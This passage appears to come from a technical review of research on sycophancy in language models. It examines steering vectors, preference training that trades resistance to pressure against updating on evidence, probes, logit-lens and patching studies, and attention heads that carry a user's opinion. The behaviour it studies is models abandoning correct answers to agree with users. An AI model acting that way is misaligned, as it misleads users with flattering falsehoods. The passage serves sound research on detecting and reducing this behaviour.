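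| Pushes towards "no" on everything equally | Falls | Falls by as much |
| Pushes towards "no", but some agreement gives way more easily | Falls | Falls by a different amount |

The vector reduced agreement with correct facts as well as agreement on sycophantic items, though far less. Agreement on sycophantic items started at 93.2% and fell by 88.9%, while agreement with correct facts started at 95.7% and fell by 14.3%. The paper does not distinguish percentages from percentage points, so the steered rate for sycophantic items could be about 4% or about 10%. A separate run at the same strength gave 9%. Buchan concluded that the third hypothesis was right.

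Elsewhere the paper gives the fall in agreement with correct facts as 20%. The two figures seem to cover different sets of facts. The unsteered model accepted the statement that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time only 55% of the time, while its agreement with the other five facts averaged 95.7%. Leaving out the dinosaur statement would make the starting rates comparable with those for sycophantic items. If the 20% covers all six facts, agreement with the dinosaur statement must have dropped from 55% to somewhere between about 5% and 30%. The fact that the model accepted least often before steering therefore probably had the largest drop in agreement.

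A one-sided test would have missed this. Such tests usually present the false side of a factual question, and the unsteered model agreed with those statements less than 6% of the time, so steering had almost no agreement to remove. Someone who tested only opinions and false claims would have seen sycophancy fall sharply while answers about facts stayed the same, and would have concluded that the vector was precise.

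### What the comparison can support

Matching the two groups by how often the model agreed does not guarantee that it agreed equally firmly. Twenty trials can hardly distinguish a 97% chance of agreeing from a 99.9% chance, but the log-odds of "yes" over "no" are about 3.5 at 97% and 6.9 at 99.9%. A fall from 93.2% to about 10% requires lowering the log-odds by roughly 4.8. The same reduction would lower agreement with a fact from 99.9% only to about 89%. The vector could therefore have lowered the log-odds equally for everything, with agreement on the settled facts staying high because their log-odds started higher.

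Buchan's results for common misconceptions count against this simpler explanation. The model agreed with the correct side of those topics only 48% of the time on average, so a push of 4.8 should have nearly eliminated that agreement. It fell by only 20%, so something other than the size of the lead must have limited the drop.

For each topic, Buchan also used the lower of the two agreement rates to measure how readily the model agreed with either side. This measure predicted the effect of steering with a correlation of 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones. Part of the correlation may arise because steering has less agreement to remove on topics where the model already rejects one side. Zoos, one of the new topics, were a clear exception. The model agreed 73% of the time that zoos are unethical and 87% of the time that they are ethical, but steering reduced agreement by only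 24%, compared with the predicted 72%.

A steering vector that looks fairly selective under one prompt can do mostly harm under another. When Buchan replaced the casual "friend" prompt with a neutral one, agreement on three of the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5% without any steering. Adding the vector at half strength then had little sycophancy to reduce, but it lowered agreement with three correct facts from 100% to 70%. Under the casual prompt, the same dose had lowered it only to 97%. Each rate for the facts is based on 30 replies, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain.

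Buchan tested mainly one model, with its weights compressed to 4 bits each, which may alter its activations. The vector worked poorly on a second model, Mistral‑7B‑Instruct, where it lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%. He built the vector from topics of every kind, so its "agree" examples included agreement with true statements. Panickssery used only questions of opinion, which may or may not have made her vector more selective than his.

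### Two kinds of agreement inside the model

Buchan then compared the activations themselves. He took conversations in which the model went on to agree, 149 about sycophantic topics and 54 about correct facts, and found the ten directions along which each group's activations varied most. Each set of ten directions defines a subspace of the possible activations. The overlap between the two subspaces, measured from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical), was 0.15, compared with 0.32 when he divided the pooled activations at random.

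The steering vector, however, lay about equally in the sycophantic subspace (31%) and the factual subspace (33%). Buchan says the distinction can be read from the activations but is not "writable" by this method. He suggests that it may be encoded in a few attention heads and diluted in the residual stream, or may emerge only as the model generates its reply. Steering individual heads could test these explanations, since it should be selective if the first is right.

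But the two groups of conversations also differ in subject, with one largely about pets, drinks and seasons and the other about vaccines, evolution and the Moon landing. Activations carry information about subject, and a random split mixes the subjects together, so the split doesn't rule out that the subspaces differ because the subjects do.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared sycophantic and genuine agreement on the same subjects, mainly arithmetic and simple facts. If a user claimed that 18 − 12 is 5, repeating the claim counted as sycophantic agreement, and if the user claimed it is 6, repeating it counted as genuine agreement. The team kept only questions that the model answered correctly and confidently when asked neutrally. They also studied extravagant praise by adding phrases such as "You are brilliant" to some responses.

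The directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise were each computed from the difference between average activations with and without that behaviour, measured at the end of the response. In Qwen3‑30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to 0.6 by layer 20 and 0.07 by layer 25. The direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Four other models showed the same pattern.

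If Llama‑3‑8B develops in a similar way, Buchan may have steered at a layer where the model represents little more than general agreement. That can't be the full explanation, because his vector was also unselective at layer 16 and had almost no effect at layer 24. The early alignment that Vennemeyer and colleagues found also makes it more likely that Buchan's two subspaces at layer 8 reflect subject matter, although the studies measured different things in different models.

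Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered the models with their directions and measured the ratio of the change in the target behaviour to the larger of the changes in the other two. For sycophantic agreement, this ratio averaged 23 across layers in Qwen3‑30B, 26 in Qwen3‑4B and 7 in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering remained selective when they first projected out the other two behaviours' directions. They could also steer praise separately, so a developer who suppresses flattery may leave the model just as likely to endorse a false claim.

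These ratios come from steering models to be more sycophantic. The models knew the answers to the selected questions and almost never agreed with a false claim without steering, so the team added the sycophantic direction to create agreement. They tested reducing agreement on a harder set based on TruthfulQA, where users suggested answers to questions that invite misconceptions. Without steering, Qwen3‑30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its replies and with true claims in 5.8%. Subtracting the sycophantic direction lowered these rates by 4.5 and 0.2 percentage points, respectively.

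The team reports a selectivity of 25.7 on this test, averaged over adding and subtracting the vector. But there was much less genuine than sycophantic agreement to begin with. Subtracting the vector removed about 9% of the sycophantic agreement and 3% of the genuine agreement, a ratio of less than three. This was still selective, but it left most of the sycophancy in place.

How separately a model represents factual and opinion sycophancy may also depend on the model. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, researchers built probes and steering vectors from one kind of sycophancy and tested them on the other. Some models had more unified representations of the two, while others had more distinct representations that interfered with each other. A vector built from opinion questions may therefore correct factual sycophancy, as Panickssery hoped, in only some models.

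### Vectors for doubt

A steering vector can reduce sycophancy even if it wasn't made from examples of sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) took vectors for three roles, Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge, from a published library. Each persona vector is the difference between a model's average activation when it plays the role and when it acts as its usual assistant. They compared these vectors with a targeted vector made by contrastive activation addition, using 300 philosophy questions on which the user stated an opinion.

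Before steering, the answer that matched the user's opinion had a lead of 1.01 in Gemma 2 27B and 3.00 in Qwen 3 32B. In Gemma, the targeted vector reduced this lead by 0.88 and the three persona vectors by 0.60 on average, or 68% as much. In Qwen, the targeted vector reduced it by 1.97 and the persona vectors by 1.93, or 98% as much.

The results differ when measured by the share of agreeing answers. On Qwen, the targeted vector lowered this share by 20.9 points, from 84%, while the persona vectors lowered it by 13 points on average. The Judge vector reduced the lead by 1.70 but the share by only 4.4 points. On Gemma, the persona vectors did slightly better than the targeted one, lowering the share by 9.2 points versus 8.9. Neither 68% nor 98% is a good general estimate of how the methods compare.

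Random vectors also reduced sycophancy on Qwen. Ten of them lowered the lead by an average of 0.76 at the strength used for the persona vectors, and by 1.10 at the targeted vector's setting. More than half of the targeted vector's effect might come from disturbing the model. Random vectors did little on Gemma, so the Gemma results are better evidence that the directions themselves mattered in that model.

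The persona vectors were nearly orthogonal to the targeted vector, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.17, so two quite different changes at the same layer can produce similar reductions in agreement. A role's name does not reliably predict its vector's effect. The Scientist and Contrarian vectors reduced sycophancy on both models, but the researchers had to add them on Gemma and subtract them on Qwen.

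Kelkar and colleagues also checked whether the persona vectors made the model reject true statements. They gave Qwen eight true claims and eight false ones, and an AI grader found the correct fact in all 16 replies under each of the Skeptic and Judge vectors. Under Devil's Advocate it found the fact in 13 and left three unresolved. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the user was right in only eight of the cases, and the unsteered model and the targeted vector also scored 16. The grader could also see which vector had produced each reply, and it credited replies for containing the right fact, whether or not the model accepted that the user was right. An earlier keyword count had seemed to favour the persona vectors, but that advantage disappeared when the replies were regraded.

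### Giving way to pressure and learning from evidence

An intervention should preserve a model's tendency to agree with true statements and to change a wrong answer when someone supplies evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, August 2026) measures the second behaviour separately from giving way to pressure.

The model first answers a question. If it is right, the user replies, "I think the answer is X. Are you sure?", where X is wrong. The rate of unsupported yielding is the share of correct answers that become wrong. If the model's first answer is wrong, it receives a note with evidence for the correct answer. The rate of rational updating is the share of wrong answers that the model then corrects. The team presented each note both as a reference and as the user's own claim.

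Four open models were tested on general questions, obscure facts, fact-checking and algebra. They deferred too much to users who offered no evidence, with average yielding ranging from 17% in Qwen3‑8B to 74% in Llama 3.2 3B. When evidence came as a reference note, the models corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong answers. Presenting the same text as the user's claim lowered that rate in every model, by between 7 and 15 percentage points.

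The team then trained the models with direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one. In one set of examples, the preferred response kept a correct answer under pressure. In another, it corrected a wrong answer in light of evidence. A third set combined the two. The table gives some results for Llama 3.1 8B, as changes in percentage points.

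| Questions | Training | Yielding | Updating on a reference | Updating on the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Pressure only | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Fact-checking | Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| Obscure facts | Pressure only | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| Obscure facts | Both | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
| Algebra | Pressure only | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| Algebra | Both | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

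On fact-checking, the model trained only to resist pressure gave up fewer correct answers, but it also often kept its wrong answers when shown evidence against them. A standard sycophancy test would have measured only the improvement.

Across the four models and four kinds of question, pressure-only training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases, but updating got worse in nine of those 12. The researchers counted any decline in updating, and some were small. In Qwen3‑8B, the model that yielded least to begin with, the training increased yielding on all four kinds of question. Training models only to imitate the preferred responses, without rejected ones for contrast, gave similar results. Yielding fell in 13 cases, and updating got worse in nine of them.

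Ma and colleagues attribute the trade-off to mechanisms that the two behaviours share. Of the 50 neurons that contributed most to each behaviour on the general questions, between 32 and 45 were the same. The average cosine similarity between the shifts that pressure and evidence caused in the residual stream ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across all combinations of model and question set.

Some of this overlap would exist even if the model handled pressure and evidence quite differently. The researchers computed both shifts by comparing a conversation that had a follow-up message with one that had none, so anything common to all follow-up messages appears in both. A neuron that helps produce whichever answer the model finally gives could also appear on both lists. Shared machinery probably doesn't make the loss of updating unavoidable, because training on both goals removed that loss for fact-checking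 while keeping most of the fall in yielding. At least part of the loss seems to come from training examples in which keeping the first answer is always right.

Steering was harder to make selective. The team tried 36 combinations of model, location and goal on the general questions, and only five improved both kinds of updating without any increase in yielding. The team then removed the part of each steering direction that lay along the other, which raised the number to ten. In one of the better cases, steering Llama 3.1's attention heads reduced yielding by 9.4 points and improved updating by 4.5 points on references and 1.5 on users' claims. However, the test had about 120 questions, so a 1.5-point gain in updating is one extra corrected answer.

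### Do these directions represent concepts at all?

In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026), Yu, Li and colleagues argue that directions labelled "correctness" or "safety" mainly track the probability the model assigns to each answer. They dispute interpreting directions as the concepts they are named after, as researchers usually do when they assume that a sycophancy vector corresponds to something like deference in the model.

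An answer basin is the set of all possible replies that lead to the same answer, such as every reply that arrives at 42. Its mass is the total probability of those replies. The hypothesis is that, before the model answers, some direction in its activations reflects how concentrated its probability is on a few answers. After it answers, another direction reflects how much mass that answer has compared with its rivals. If so, a probe for correctness would work because correct answers usually have more mass.

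To test this, Yu and colleagues used accurate labels to train two sets of probes to recognise correct answers. They trained one set only on questions where the model favoured the correct answer, and the other only on questions where it favoured the wrong one. On new questions, the first set chose the right answer more often than a simple baseline based on the text's probability, and the second set did so less often, in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. They also trained probes on pairs of wrong answers, labelled only by which was more probable. On a set of science questions, one such probe for Qwen2.5‑7B picked the correct answer 78% of the time, compared with 50% for the baseline.

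These results show that answer probability is easy to read from a model's activations and can mislead a probe, but not that correctness is absent from them. A probe uses whatever best predicts its labels, and in the second condition low probability predicted correctness perfectly. One of the team's tests suggests that the probes had learned something more. On maths problems that a model solved step by step, the probe trained where wrong answers were more probable still picked the correct answer on 70.7% of questions, compared with 78.7% for the other probe. If it had learned only to prefer improbable answers, it should have done much worse on problems that the model usually solves.

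The steering experiment is harder to dismiss, because the vector stayed fixed. Yu and colleagues built it from correct answers minus wrong ones and added it to a small base model, Gemma 3 4B. The vector strengthened whichever preference the model already had, even when the model favoured the wrong answer. They found this on questions about social bias and about safety, but in only one model, and they measured a change in relative preference, which need not change the model's answer.

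They did not test sycophancy, but their idea may apply to it. In a sycophantic model the agreeing answer is usually the more probable one, so a vector that contrasts agreeing with disagreeing may also contrast probable answers with improbable ones. Subtracting it would then weaken whichever answer was more probable. Some of the Llama 2 results fit this, since subtraction moved both agreement and the general-knowledge score towards 0.5, the score of an undecided model. But adding the vector should then have raised agreement, and instead agreement fell. Buchan's vector should likewise have made the model more willing to accept that the Earth is flat. It didn't, though "no" may have been so much more probable that a small change didn't show.

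Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement, but these could instead reflect how probable the model's answer normally is. They kept only questions on which the model gave the correct answer a high probability, so sycophantic agreement always meant giving a normally improbable answer, and genuine agreement meant giving a probable one. To test this explanation, researchers would have to compare the model's agreement with correct and incorrect users on questions where, asked neutrally, it gives both users' answers the same probability.

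## Whether the correct answer survives inside a sycophantic model

When a model that can answer a question correctly gives the user's wrong answer instead, its activations may still contain the correct one. If so, an intervention near the end of the computation could restore the correct answer without changing whatever inclines the model to defer. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the layer at which the two answers diverge and concluded that the user's opinion overrides what the model has learned. The peer-reviewed version (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same main results.

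### Where the two answers part

Seven models of similar size (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, OLMoE, OPT, Falcon and Pythia) answered four-option MMLU questions under two prompts. The plain prompt contained only the question and an instruction to reply with a letter. The other added a user's opinion before the question, such as "I believe the right answer is B", and always named a wrong option. With the opinion added, the models chose the user's option on 63.7% of questions on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. These rates include questions a model would have got wrong anyway, so they overstate how often the opinion replaced a correct answer.

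In Llama and Qwen, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to read a score l for each option at every layer. They rescaled the scores so that the leading option gets 1 and the last gets 0:

DS(x) = (l_x − l_min) / (l_max − l_min)

In Llama, which has 32 layers, the correct option and the user's option scored about the same up to layer 10, whether or not the prompt included the user's opinion. The scores diverged between layers 16 and 19, where the correct option scored higher with the plain prompt and the user's option scored higher when the prompt included the opinion. In Qwen, which has 28 layers, the shift came at about layer 22.

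The curves for Llama don't show (C) getting ahead and (B) then overtaking it, which is what "overridden" suggests. When the prompt includes an opinion, Wang and colleagues write, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". The opinion seems to have kept that preference from forming, at least in any form the lens can detect.

After rescaling, scores of 10, 20, 0 and 5 give the same four values as scores of 0.010, 0.020, 0 and 0.005, so the curves show which option leads but not how far apart the original scores were. The curves are also averages, so they could hide questions on which the correct answer led for a while.

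### What the patches restored

To test for a causal effect, the team swapped activations between runs with and without the opinion. They chose the layer where the two runs' provisional outputs differed most by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For Llama, the paper gives this layer as about 23 in one place and 32 in another, and the team made the swap at layer 32. Putting the activation from the run without the opinion into the run with it reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%. The reverse swap raised it to 47%.

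Layer 32 is Llama's last, so only the step that turns the vector into scores comes after it. Swapping activations there is close to swapping the answers themselves, and the figures are consistent with that. When users stated an opinion along with their level of expertise, Llama agreed 46 to 49% of the time, about the rate that the reverse patch produced. If the 36% means percentage points, the other patch lowered agreement to about 11%. A model that ignored the user and got a third of the questions wrong would pick the user's option about that often by chance.

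Whichever layer researchers choose, patching also cannot show that the correct answer was present in the run with a stated opinion, because it copies the answer from a run without one. Restoring the answer this way shows only that the later layers can use it.

### Claims of expertise

Wang and colleagues also had users describe themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts, which made little difference. Llama agreed with beginners on 48.7% of questions and with experts on 45.8%, while Qwen's rate fell from 43.0% to 39.5%. The team says the effect stayed within 4.4% for every model, but its table shows Pythia's rate rising from 51.3% to 58.5%. Llama's last-layer activations for the three levels overlapped in a two-dimensional projection, and the team concluded from this that models do not encode a user's authority.

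In another of their experiments, the prompt attributed the opinion to someone else ("they believe"). Agreement was 13.6% lower on average, but the person's expertise now mattered. Llama followed beginners on 23.9% of questions and experts on 35.3%. Qwen's figures were 23.5% and 34.1%, and the other two models with assistant training, Mistral and OLMoE, followed experts more by 6 and 9 points. The models therefore almost certainly encode expertise in some form. This agrees with Yao and colleagues' finding that models shift more for a professor than for an unreliable stranger. The null result probably applies only to users' descriptions of themselves, and perhaps only to the stilted wording of these prompts ("As a Rookie in Professional Psychology").

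### Degraded or replaced

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, tested the same Llama model on 400 humanities questions. They kept only questions where it gave the correct answer a probability above 80% when asked plainly. Because they were mainly interested in systems where several models exchange answers, the user's message in the standard condition quoted three other models arguing for the same wrong option and added that all three agreed. Other conditions presented this text as the model's own earlier replies or as the output of a tool. In another, a single user insisted on the wrong answer. Every prompt ended with "The correct answer is (", which forced the model to produce a letter next.

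They trained a linear probe at each layer to read the correct letter from the last token's activation on plain prompts, then froze the probe and applied it to activations under pressure. Accuracy should fall towards 25%, the rate for guessing among four letters, if pressure only degrades the signal, and below 25% if the activation now indicates a wrong letter.

| Pressure | Questions shifted to the wrong answer | Accuracy of the frozen probe, final layer |
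|---|---|---|
| Three unnamed perspectives, weak arguments | 10.3% | 88.5% |
| One insistent user | 44.0% | 35.5% |
| Three named models in agreement | 75.8% | 18.8% |
| The same, as the model's own replies | 97.8% | 1.5% |
| The same, as a tool's output | 98.0% | 0.8% |

The middle column gives the share of questions whose activation at layer 25 was closer to the average for the wrong letter than to the average for the correct one, though the paper often discusses it as if it were a count of answers. The jury figures may be too low, because roughly one in five of the strong arguments accidentally supported the correct answer. Excluding the affected questions raised the 75.8% figure to 85.2%.

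Under the strongest pressure the probe was almost always wrong, which degradation cannot explain. The result for a single user, the case closest to ordinary sycophancy, is ambiguous. An accuracy of 35.5% could mean that the signal weakened on most questions, or that the correct letter survived on some questions and the user's letter replaced it on others. The probe's mistakes would help distinguish these explanations, since they should cluster on the user's letter if it replaced the correct one and spread over all three wrong letters if the signal degraded. Kumarappan and Mujoo report overall accuracy but don't break down the mistakes by letter.

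The probe may also have learned to read the letter the model is about to give rather than the correct letter. On the plain prompts used for training, the two were nearly always the same, so the probe had no way to learn the difference. If it reads the coming answer under pressure, accuracy below chance at the final layer means that the model is about to answer wrongly, which is little evidence about what else the activation contains. The correct letter could persist in another direction. To find it, researchers would have to train a new probe on activations recorded under pressure, for the same reason that an old probe can fail after steering.

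The probe also read only the last token. In the standard condition, the jury's text comes after the question, so it cannot affect the activations at the question's tokens, as long as both prompts begin the same way. Anything the model computes about the answer at those tokens is therefore preserved at every layer. Wang and colleagues put the opinion first in their prompts, so it could affect how the model processed the question from the start.

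### Layers 14 to 18

Kumarappan and Mujoo report the frozen probe's accuracy under pressure for the final layer only. Their evidence about earlier layers comes from the logit lens and from patching. Under pressure from a jury of three named models, the wrong answer first ranked above the correct one in the logit lens at layer 17. The pressure lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.76. Patching in a clean activation at layers 10 to 12 recovered none of this, presumably because later attention heads still attended to the jury's text. A patch at layer 14 recovered 0.29 and one at layer 16 recovered 0.67. From layer 18 onwards, patches recovered about 97% of the loss.

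The pressure therefore reaches the last token mostly between layers 14 and 18, and the same layers matter in Mistral 7B. Attention heads carried nearly all of the effect, while patching the multilayer perceptrons did almost nothing. Kumarappan and Mujoo contrast this with the "late-layer" shift that Wang and colleagues describe, but the two studies nearly agree for Llama, where Wang and colleagues found that the answers diverged between layers 16 and 19.

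When a single user asserted a wrong answer, the layer at which it took the lead varied more. This happened at layer 27 on humanities questions and at layer 16 on questions that require calculation. The share of questions that shifted was also higher for calculation, at 65.5% compared with 44% for humanities. Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that a model can check a claim more easily against a stored fact than against something it has to work out. The late shift on humanities questions leaves the most room for a true override, in which the correct answer leads through the middle layers and then loses. But there may have been no clear leader before the wrong answer took over. Agreement also rose by about 16 points with each step in the user's tone from uncertain to authoritative.

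### Taking the push away

If the correct answer were still intact inside the model, it should return once an intervention weakens the wrong one. Kumarappan and Mujoo tested this in two ways, neither of which used an activation copied from a plain run of the same question.

They first computed the average difference between pressured and plain activations at layer 25 and subtracted four times this vector. The probability of the wrong answer fell by 32.5 points, but that of the correct answer rose by only 10.5. They also used a sparse autoencoder, which is trained to break an activation down into thousands of features. On 50 questions, they took the 100 features that pressure had changed most and reset them to their average values on plain prompts. The probability of the wrong answer fell by 21.9 points, and that of the correct answer rose by 3.5. In both cases, most of the probability removed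 from the wrong answer went to the other two wrong options.

This is evidence against the idea that the model retains a correct answer that an intervention could recover, though the interventions were crude. An average over many questions has no information about which letter is correct for a particular question. If the model still represented the correct letter, but only weakly, either change might have damaged that representation further.

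Nearly all of the second effect came from restoring features that pressure had weakened. Reversing features it had strengthened lowered the wrong answer's probability by only 2.3 points. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that pressure mainly suppresses the model's normal reasoning rather than activating a special sycophancy circuit. However, some of the weakened features tracked an answer letter or a school subject, so "reasoning" may overstate what they do.

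### Models without preference training

Base models also shift to wrong answers, as they did in the tests by Yao and colleagues. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base and assistant versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen on questions that both versions answered confidently. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the base model shifted to the wrong answer at least as often as the assistant version. When the jury's text appeared as the model's own replies, base Qwen shifted on 92% of questions and the assistant version on 38%. In both versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the lens showed the change within about two layers.

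Preference training is therefore not needed to produce this vulnerability. It is less clear whether such training reduces the influence of other people's answers. The filter treats a probability of 85% the same as one of 99%, so the assistant versions may have shifted less only because they started with higher probabilities. Also, once three sources have named (B), a base model may complete "The correct answer is (" with that letter by copying it rather than deferring to them.

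The forced ending matters for assistant models too. Kumarappan and Mujoo at first found that, when four models agreed, Llama shifted on 68% of questions without the ending and 80% with it. When they calibrated the measure on more data, the 68% fell to 49%, while the rate with all four models supporting the correct answer rose from 8% to 39%. The evidence for replacement is much stronger when the model must produce a letter immediately than when it can begin its reply freely.

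### Registering that the user is wrong

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) asked whether a sycophantic model still detects the user's mistake. One set of prompts gave a right or wrong answer to a trivia question as the user's belief ("I believe the answer is... Am I correct?"). Another asked whether a statement was true or false, with no user opinion. Pandey measured how much each attention head's average output changed between right and wrong answers, then compared the heads that changed most in each setting.

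The two lists contained largely the same heads. In Gemma 2 2B, 13 of the top 15 appeared on both, where chance would give about one. Across twelve models with up to 72 billion parameters, the median overlap was 67%. When Pandey silenced the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B, the model's agreement with wrong claims rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on true-or-false questions went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the models register the error but agree anyway, and that these heads control deference.

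But the heads may track whether a claim is true and have little to do with the user. Both versions of the "Am I correct?" prompt contain a user's opinion, so subtracting one from the other cancels the effect of including an opinion and leaves the difference between a false claim and a true one. Heads that detect falsehoods would therefore top both lists regardless of how the model treated its users.

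Pandey also tested matters of taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, which have no true answer. Many of the same heads ranked highly, but they wrote in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one found with factual prompts, and silencing them had small effects that differed in sign between models. Pandey concludes that the heads do not merely carry a general truth signal, but the same result would be expected if the factual direction did track truth. The silencing result in Gemma answers the objection better, because silencing heads that only judged truth should have reduced accuracy, though other heads may be able to judge bare statements without them. In Qwen3 8B, silencing the shared heads lowered agreement by 61 points, so their effect on deference is not fixed.

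The name "sycophancy direction" could also mislead a developer. When Pandey projected this direction out of Gemma 2 27B, agreement with wrong claims rose from 10.5% to 100%, apparently because the direction carried the signal that the user was mistaken.

It is harder to establish whether models register the error and still agree. The measurements average over all prompts, and Gemma 2 2B resisted most wrong claims, so the error signal could come mainly from the cases where it resisted. Qwen3 8B is a clearer case because it agreed with every wrong claim in the test. A probe trained to separate wrong from right user claims also separated false from true statements, with an AUROC of at least 0.83, so the error was readable even though it did not change the answer. However, the model scored only 50% on true-or-false questions, as it would if it always said yes, so it may not have been deferring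 to the user.

The shared heads also persisted through training. Between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which differ only in their later training, sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, while the overlap among the top 72 heads fell from 57 to 51. Pandey also trained two smaller models against sycophancy with direct preference optimisation. Agreement with wrong claims fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral 7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma 2 2B, but the probe still carried over from user claims to bare statements about as well as before.

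Pandey describes this as training that masks the circuit without removing it. But if the heads detect errors, a developer should want them to survive, and their survival doesn't show that the inclination to agree also survived. In another pair of models, further training made sycophancy 3.6 times as common but barely changed the similarity between the two rankings of heads. How often a model gives in must therefore depend largely on something other than this similarity.

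### Knowing that (B) is wrong

A model can detect that the user is mistaken without having the correct answer ready to give. To answer "Am I correct?", it only needs to detect that the claim is false, and on a four-option question, rejecting (B) still leaves three candidates. This may be why, when Kumarappan and Mujoo weakened the wrong answer, most of its probability went to other wrong answers.

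"Overridden" therefore describes the error signal better than it describes the correct answer, most clearly in Qwen3 8B. When Llama 3.1 8B faces several sources that agree, the evidence best supports saying that the answer at the last token is "replaced" from about layer 17. Mistral 7B behaves similarly under patching. When a single user gives an opinion, the evidence from Llama is consistent with a preference for the correct answer that fails to form on some questions and holds on others, though some degradation is still possible.

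A late intervention that only weakens the user's answer may not recover the correct one. In Llama, an intervention would be more likely to recover it at layers 14 to 18, while attention heads are still moving information about the user's pressure to the last token, or if it made later heads attend to the question's tokens again.

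## How the user's opinion enters the answer, and what removing it requires

Kumarappan and Mujoo's patches suggest that in Llama 3.1 8B, pressure reaches the last token mostly between layers 14 and 18, through attention heads. Some of those heads may carry the user's opinion, while others carry the answer the model has selected. A developer has to tell them apart to block the user's opinion without damaging the heads that carry the answer. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, using the assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

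### Three versions of one question

In one of their examples, the correct answer is (D), helium, and option (B) is hydrogen. The researchers ran the model on three versions of the question:

| Run | User's opinion | Helium's label | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | (D) | (D) |
| Deceptive | "I believe the answer is (B)" | (D) | (B) |
| Label-swapped | None | (B) | (B) |

In the label-swapped run, the two options swap letters but their text stays in place, so (B) is now correct. The model's answer changes from (D) to (B) in both this run and the deceptive run, but only the deceptive run contains an opinion. A component that matters in both runs is probably involved in finding an answer, while one that matters only in the deceptive run is probably involved in handling the opinion.

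The team drew 2,476 questions from 15 subjects in science, medicine and engineering, leaving out mathematics because calculation may work differently. For the main experiments, they kept a question only if the model answered it correctly, still chose the right content after every swap of labels or text, and gave way to at least one wrong opinion. Llama gave way at least once on 32.8% of the questions that passed the other checks. Every prompt ended with the start of a reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the model had to give a letter immediately.

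### The opinion arrives before the answer

The logit lens shows all four options in Llama staying near 25% probability up to layer 16. From layer 17, the probability of the correct answer rises sharply in the plain run, as does that of the user's answer in the deceptive run. This matches Wang and colleagues' finding, but the lens detects only information already in the form of an answer.

To look for earlier signs, Chen and colleagues copied the last token's activation from the plain run into each of the other runs, one layer at a time. Let Δ be the model's score for the plain run's answer minus its score for the other run's answer, here (D) minus (B). The effect of a patch at layer l is the normalised logit difference,

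Δ̄(l) = (Δ_patched(l) − Δ_target) / (Δ_plain − Δ_target),

where "target" means the run that receives the patch. A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the plain run's preference. Suppose (D) leads by 4 in the plain run and trails by 2 in the deceptive run. If it leads by 1 after the patch, the value is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 0.5.

Patches into Llama's label-swapped run did almost nothing up to layer 16, then abruptly worked at layer 17. Patches into the deceptive run began to work at about layer 12. So the last token already carries something that pushes the model towards the user's answer several layers before it carries any answer. Chen and colleagues call the arrival of this influence "opinion registration" and the later step "answer retrieval". Retrieval begins after layer 17 in Mistral and after layer 27 in Gemma, which has more layers.

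The team then patched the output of each head separately. In Llama's later layers, a head's effect in the deceptive run closely followed its effect in the label-swapped run, with a correlation of 0.85. These are the answer-retrieval heads. The correlation was only 0.26 before layer 17, where a few heads, called the opinion heads, had a strong effect in the deceptive run alone. Linear probes supported this division. They could read the user's answer well from the opinion heads' output, but not the correct one, and could read whichever answer the model was about to give from the retrieval heads' output.

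*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) suggests how the two groups might interact. It concludes that similar late heads copy whichever option they attend to and do little reasoning. Persuasion works largely by changing where they attend. In the helium example, the registered opinion would direct the late heads to hydrogen, and they would copy its label. Disabling these heads would be a poor way to reduce sycophancy, because the model also needs them for correct answers.

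### Taking out the opinion heads

Patching an opinion head with its activations from the plain run, where the prompt omits the user's opinion, removes only the opinion's effect on that head. Ablating the head also removes everything else it contributes. Ablation is still closer to a method developers could use, because a deployed model has no plain run to copy from.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
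|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy after patching the strongest heads | 13.5% (4 heads) | 18.6% (10 heads) | 23.0% (10 heads) |
| Largest gain in accuracy under a wrong opinion, one head ablated | 44% | 16.0% | 17.8% |
| Largest loss of plain accuracy, one head ablated | 6% | 4.9% | 5.3% |

Chen and colleagues ablated attention heads one after another, starting with those that gave the best results alone. The largest gain and the largest loss may come from different heads. Sycophancy starts at 100% in each case. In Llama, ablating a small set of heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement with little loss of plain accuracy. The opinion is spread over more heads in the other two models. Patching ten further heads in Gemma lowered its sycophancy rate from 23.0% to 13.1%.

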